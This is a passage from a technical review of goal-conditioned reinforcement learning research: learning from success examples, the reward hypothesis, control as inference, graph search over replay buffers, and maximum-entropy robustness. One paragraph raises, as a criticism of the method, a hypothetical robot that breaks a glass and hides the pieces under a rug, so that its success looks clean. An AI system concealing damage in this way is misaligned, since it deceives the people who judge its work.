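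Someone must still choose the success examples, and this can also take insight. For the drawer task, the researchers placed the robot's gripper on the handle in every example. This gives the robot a hint about how to open the drawer, and a person who just photographed an open drawer might not think of it. Arranging a scene requires no mathematics or programming, so more people can plausibly do it than can write a reward function, but the experiments did not measure how long either job takes a person.

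The examples may also share a feature that the user did not intend to be part of the task. If every photograph of a set table was taken on a sunny afternoon, daylight may become part of the task. The usual remedy is to vary the examples. Nasiriany and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to 30 to 50 examples, so features that varied freely among them had little effect. In one test, their robot had to put a red object in a box and ignore three others. But users can vary only the features they think of. RCE's worst-case analysis does not solve this problem, because it reweights the existing examples and cannot add the missing ones.

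A more serious objection is that success examples show the outcome but not how the agent reached it. A photograph of a set table does not show whether the robot broke a glass and hid the pieces under the rug. Visible damage may count against an outcome, since no success example contains it, but hidden damage does not. Discounting also gives the agent an incentive to hurry. A reward function misses hidden damage too unless its designer anticipates it, but the designer can then add a penalty. An agent trained on examples needs an additional constraint. Designers cannot simply add demonstrations of careful behaviour to the success examples, because RCE handled intermediate states poorly.

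Some tasks have no end state, such as balancing on a unicycle or avoiding collisions. RCE can handle balancing to some extent, because an agent that stays upright keeps returning to success states. It is less suited to avoidance, because with γ = 0.99, a single step of failure lowers the objective by at most 1% if the agent recovers immediately.

Fu and colleagues addressed this problem by letting the user choose the type of query. Under an "ALL" query, an event must happen at every step, so one certain failure reduces the probability of success to zero. Under an "ANY" query, the event must happen at least once. In a test with a simulated running robot, the average distance to the target was almost the same under both queries, at 1.33 for ALL and 1.35 for ANY. The closest approach was 2.01 for ALL and 0.97 for ANY. The same photographs can be used with either query, so the user has to specify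 the query as well as the examples.

### Rewards, examples and the range of possible goals

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, holds that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. If it is true, a reward function can express any goal that examples of success can, and the only reason to use examples is that they are more convenient.

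Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treated a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent this ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: the ranking compares any two options, even if it rates them equal.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
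- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change their order.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor for that step.

Bowling and colleagues also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

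Critics deny that all goals meet these conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that completeness excludes values that people may consider incomparable, such as happiness and justice, and that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind and gives efficient algorithms for identifying such tasks. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds that an animal's separate drives do not always reduce to one number. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own.

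These objections do little to support the use of success examples. RCE still maximises an expected sum of a reward, (1 − γ) × p(success | s), that depends only on the current state, so it cannot express any goal that such rewards cannot express. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and replaces the reward function with goals, constraints and a model of the world. Separate constraints would at least let the user rule out broken glasses.

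Nasiriany and colleagues showed that data can also express any state-based reward. For any reward r(s), maximising the logarithm of a goal distribution proportional to e^r(s) is equivalent to maximising r. Conversely, examples split 90 to 10 between two states imply a difference in reward of log 9, or about 2.2. This interpretation equates frequency with desirability, so it would favour the eye-level shelf even if the person had merely used it more often.

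With the 30 to 50 examples, their method consistently beat VICE on three tasks and came close to the performance of an agent given the true reward. The general result is harder to use because it requires a family of distributions flexible enough to represent the reward. A Gaussian cannot represent several separate solutions because it has only one peak. Severe penalties are also hard to convey through examples. A state with a reward 10 points below another should appear about once for every 22,000 appearances of the better state. A set of 50 photographs would almost certainly include neither a minor disaster nor a major one, so the agent could not learn from it which was worse.

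## Inferring long routes and preparing for change

Inferring something means working out how probable it is from what you already know, as a doctor infers an illness from a fever. In his dissertation, Eysenbach supposes that the robot has reached its goal, then infers the actions that took it there and, on a long route, the places it passed through.

### Two meanings of inference

Control as inference, the older approach, starts from a reward function. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches to every time step a yes-or-no variable O, meaning "this step was optimal", and defines its probability by the reward:

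p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. The agent then assumes every step was optimal and infers its actions. When nothing is random, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the best trajectory is also the most probable.

Nobody observes O, because it exists only through the designer's scores. In the dissertation, by contrast, success is an event that recordings can show, such as a plate being on the table. One could check an estimate of p(g | s, a) by letting the robot try many times and counting how often it succeeds.

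The difference matters when actions have random results. Suppose carrying plates one at a time always loses 1 point, while carrying the whole stack loses nothing half the time and 10 points the other half, when the robot drops it. The expected rewards are −1 for single plates and −5 for the stack, but the average exponentials of the rewards are 0.37 and 0.50. An agent with no prior preference would therefore infer that it should carry the stack 58% of the time. Levine explains that this kind of inference favors lucky outcomes as well as good actions.

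His remedy is variational inference, which searches for the best approximate answer within a restricted family. Here, every answer in the family must keep the real odds of dropping the stack, so the agent infers only its own actions. This gives maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Such an agent would carry the stack about 2% of the time.

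Eysenbach and Levine (2019) objected to this repair in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*. They argued that if one has to replace the likelihood with a lower bound to get sensible behaviour, the likelihood was probably the wrong thing to maximise. Their criticism does not apply to p(g | s, a). If success means an unbroken set of plates on the table, carrying them one at a time succeeds every time and carrying them in a stack succeeds half the time, so maximising the probability of success correctly favours carrying them one at a time.

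*Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* is closer to the dissertation because it also conditions on reaching a goal state. Its reward is based on the log probability that the next state is the goal, as estimated by a learned one-step model. The method penalises departures from a default policy and can learn when the robot is likely to reach the goal.

Because this method averages logarithms, it penalizes risk far more heavily than C-Learning does. Suppose the arrival time is fixed and an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the robot stuck for good. The average then includes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so any route certain to reach the goal scores higher. C-Learning would score the action only 0.1% below one that always works and takes the same time. Learned models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty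 is large but finite.

### The agent's own uncertainty

Control as inference also ignores the agent's uncertainty about the world, as O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) objected in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses from a list of actions. The first always gives 1 point. The second always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent does not know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. Trying the second action once reveals which and loses at most 3 points compared with the first, so an agent with many rounds ahead should try it immediately.

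An agent that follows control as inference averages the two possibilities and gives the second action a value of 0. With 100 actions and the usual exponential weights, it picks that action about once in 270 rounds. Thompson sampling, a much older method, draws one possible world according to its probability and acts as if that world were real. If both worlds are equally likely, it tries the second action with probability one half each round until it learns which world is real. O'Donoghue and his co-authors also showed that a small change to control as inference, called K-learning, takes the agent's uncertainty into account and provably performs well.

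The objection applies only in part to methods that learn the probability of an outcome directly. Their probabilities refer to real events, so they avoid the charge that "optimality" has little to do with what the agent has reason to believe. But C-Learning and the contrastive critic each return a single estimate. An estimate of 50% could rest on a thousand attempts or on a network's extrapolation to a door that the robot has never opened, and it doesn't show how much the robot would learn by trying the door. Exploration therefore requires something else, such as random actions or deliberately choosing unfamiliar practice goals.

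In practice this may matter less than the theory suggests. *A Single Goal is All You Need*, a Princeton RL lab paper by Liu, Tang and Eysenbach at ICLR 2025, reports that exploration emerges from contrastive reinforcement learning without rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. On his home page, Eysenbach wrote more cautiously that skills and directed exploration "seem to emerge". An empirical result like this is not a guarantee, and his June 2025 tutorial slides for Princeton University still listed exploration as an obstacle to reinforcement learning, along with long horizons and sparse rewards.

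### Why distant goals are hard

An agent early in training almost never reaches a goal a hundred steps away, so its recordings contain few examples of how to do so. The critic must also detect small differences in value. With γ = 0.99, wasting one step lowers the value of an action by 1%, a difference that a neural network's errors can easily hide. With γ = 0.9, the value of a goal a hundred steps away is about 0.00003 even on the best route. The best route may also first lead away from the goal, for example out of a room and around a wall.

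Short trips are much easier, and a policy can chain them together to cover a long route. If it completes five-step trips 98% of the time, it will complete four in a row 92% of the time. The hard part is choosing the waypoints.

### Searching through stored observations

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, chose them with a graph. The replay buffer is the agent's store of past observations. During training, the agent receives −1 at every step until it arrives, so the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. The same network that guides the policy therefore also estimates distances. To reach a distant goal, the program does the following:

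1. It treats each stored observation as a node in a graph.
2. It links two nodes if the predicted distance between them is below a set limit.
3. It adds the current observation and the goal, then finds the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for route planning.
4. It tells the policy to head for the first waypoint, or for the goal itself if that is closer and within the limit.
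5. It plans again as the robot moves.

Because the graph links observations from separate recordings, the search can do the stitching that the contrastive critic does poorly.

Shortest-path search is also sensitive to errors in the network's distance estimates. A store of 1,000 observations has almost a million ordered pairs. If the network wrongly rates one pair in ten thousand as close together, the graph contains about a hundred false shortcuts, and the search will use any that appear to shorten the route. Eysenbach and his advisers called such errors "wormholes". They trained several networks separately and combined their estimates, since different networks are less likely to produce the same false shortcut.

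The main experiment took place in simulated houses. The agent saw a panorama made of four small images and could move north, south, east or west. It had no map or record of its position. For each distance from 2 to 20 steps, the researchers drew 30 pairs of start and goal positions, allowed 100 steps per attempt, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Search on the Replay Buffer reached about 90% of goals even at the longer distances, while the success rates of all four earlier methods fell quickly as distance increased.

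The second-best method, semi-parametric topological memory (SPTM), also searched a graph of past observations. When the researchers gave their own system SPTM's policy, its performance did not change, so the policy did not explain the gap between the two methods. Their system's distance estimates, however, predicted more accurately which places the policy could reach.

The system also worked in houses it had not seen in training, after collecting 1,000 random observations in each. It reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without search, the same policy reached fewer than 20% of the nearer goals and almost none of the farther ones. The remaining decline suggests that the learned distances transfer imperfectly to new rooms.

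Akella's warning about learned distances in random environments applies here too. Search on the Replay Buffer puts all distances of N steps or more into one category, so a failure counts as N steps. The technical setting N therefore determines how much risk the robot takes. The robot with the plate can go around the rug in three steps or cross it in one, with a 15% risk of getting stuck. The expected distance across the rug is 0.85 + 0.15N, so the robot crosses when N = 10 (2.35 steps) and goes around when N = 20 (3.85 steps).

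### Waypoints as hidden variables

The 2019 method searches only after training, so the search cannot improve the policy. In *C-Planning*, Zhang, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) moved the search into training and derived it as a form of inference. *Ben Eysenbach Thesis Defense* cites an ICLR 2022 paper for the probabilistic interpretation of planning, and C-Planning fits that description.

Suppose the robot starts in s₀, ends in g, and passes through an unknown waypoint w. Two stopping clocks run one after the other, the first until the robot is at w and the second until it is at g. Then

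p(g | s₀) = sum over all w of p(w | s₀) × p(g | w)

For any distribution q over waypoints, the logarithm of this probability is at least

average over q of [ log p(w | s₀) + log p(g | w) − log q(w) ]

C-Planning raises this lower bound by expectation maximisation, a standard technique for models with hidden variables, which alternates between two steps:

1. **Inference.** Keep the policy fixed and set q(w) proportional to p(w | s₀) × p(g | w), where the robot aims for w on the first leg.
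2. **Training.** Draw waypoints from q, send the robot to them before sending it to the goal, and train the policy on the resulting data with C-Learning.

Take three possible waypoints on the way to the table:

| Waypoint | Reaches it from the start | Reaches the table from there | Product | Share of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Counter | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 64% |
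| Chair beside the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 18% |

The hallway is easy to reach but brings the robot little closer to the table, and the chair is almost as hard to reach as the table itself, so the program usually practises going by way of the counter. Once the robot can walk the shortest route reliably, every place on that route has the same product, and each step that a detour adds multiplies the product by γ. In a four-room maze, Zhang and colleagues saw that the waypoints were scattered at first but ended up evenly spread along the best route.

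The program draws a batch of stored states, rather than generating imaginary ones, and weights each state by the product of C-Learning's odds for the two legs. The policy and classifier learn as they do in C-Learning, and only the way the robot collects data changes. After training, the robot heads straight for the goal with no search.

One main test used three two-dimensional mazes with routes of up to 50 steps, in which an agent that always moved towards its goal would get stuck. The researchers compared C-Planning with C-Learning alone, a version of Search on the Replay Buffer built on C-Learning, and a variant that used waypoints to change the training objective instead of the data. C-Planning learned fastest and came closest to its goal in all three mazes, and was the only method to make any progress in the largest.

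C-Planning also did best on three robot-arm tasks with several objects, where adding search at test time did not improve C-Learning. This qualifies the 2019 result, because search can only combine skills that the policy already has. C-Planning gained nothing from extra search at test time. Without that search, it chose actions 1.74 times as fast as a planner with four waypoints and 4.71 times as fast as one with 16.

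The lower bound holds for any choice of q. But the waypoints match the states an optimal policy would visit only if the robot reaches every waypoint it aims for and the estimated probabilities already describe the optimal policy. Neither condition holds early in training, when the robot most needs the waypoints. C-Planning also draws every waypoint from stored states, so it cannot propose a place the robot has never seen. The objection about uncertainty therefore applies here too.

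### Probability or its logarithm

C-Planning works with the logarithm of the probability of success, whereas C-Learning maximises the probability itself. For one start and one goal, both objectives have the same best policy. They differ when a single network must serve many goals and cannot do equally well at all of them. For example, one change might raise success at an easy goal from 50% to 60%, while another raises success at a hard goal from 1% to 5%. The first change adds more to the average probability, because it gains 10 percentage points rather than 4, but the second adds far more to the average logarithm, because it raises the logarithm for its goal by 1.61 rather than 0.18.

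*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this choice has practical consequences. Its subject is tasks with a right-or-wrong result, such as mathematics problems for language models. The paper proves that ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only the first term of a series for the logarithm:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Its algorithm adds later terms by making more attempts at each problem. This takes only a tiny change to the program, which divides the training signal by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number of attempts. On mathematical reasoning, the trained models were up to 20 times as efficient at test time as models trained with GRPO, a widely used method, when a perfect checker could pick out correct answers.

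The result supports the dissertation's view that probability theory can suggest better training objectives. It also clarifies the dispute over likelihood, because Eysenbach and Levine had criticised the likelihood of an "optimality" defined by exponentiated rewards, whereas the 2026 paper maximises the likelihood of an observable success. However, a problem with no successful attempts still contributes no training signal, so the new objective does not remove the need for waypoints when a goal is far away.

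### When the world changes

A robot that has learned one route perfectly may fail when somebody moves a chair. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning offers some protection because its entropy bonus leads the agent to learn several ways of doing the same task. The 2019 paper by Eysenbach and Levine gives a simple case in which variety helps, where an agent does not know which task it must solve and keeps trying until it succeeds. If the plates are in the left cupboard with probability 0.8 and in the right one with probability 0.2, a robot without memory should look left two times in three, because the best frequencies are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. It then needs 1.8 attempts on average. If it always looked left, it might never find them. A robot that remembered its last attempt would need only 1.2, so randomness partly replaces memory.

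*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extended the argument to disturbances that an adversary chooses. When the adversary changes the reward, the worst case over a certain set of reward functions is equivalent to the maximum entropy objective.

Suppose the left stack of plates pays 2 and the right stack pays 1. The adversary may replace these with any rewards x and y that satisfy

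exp(2 − x) + exp(1 − y) ≤ 2

The original rewards meet this condition exactly. To lower one reward, the adversary has to raise the other.

| Policy | Original reward | Worst allowed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Left 73%, right 27% (maximum entropy) | 1.73 | 1.62 |

The mixed policy gives up some reward in the familiar world and loses much less in the worst one.

The second theorem concerns changes in how the world responds to actions. Here the maximum entropy objective is only a lower bound on worst-case performance, and the agent must train on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

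(1/T) × log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state

T is the number of steps in an episode. The guarantee covers new dynamics that do not make previously likely transitions too improbable, on average over the agent's behaviour. Within this limit, an adversary can make large changes in a few places or small changes in many. The limit is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a larger entropy bonus gives more protection.

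To test this, the researchers trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the shift of the hole that hurt each policy most. With small shifts, the ordinary and maximum entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum entropy policy solved the task, and neither policy solved it with larger shifts. In another test, they moved a puck while the robot was pushing it. Only the policy with the largest entropy bonus withstood the larger disturbances, as the theory predicts.

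The guarantee has several limits. Computing the pessimistic reward requires knowing how random the world is in each state, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The set of permitted changes also differs from the sets engineers normally use in robust control, and Eysenbach and Levine did not establish how they are related. The set excludes a solid new wall, because the wall reduces the probability of a formerly possible movement to zero. The agent often got around new obstacles in their experiments, but the theorem does not explain that success.

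The theorem also fits awkwardly with the rest of the dissertation. It requires a reward above zero for every state and action, because the pessimistic reward contains the logarithm of the original reward. But the reward implicit in a goal-reaching task is zero wherever the robot cannot reach the goal on its next step, which for a distant goal is almost everywhere.
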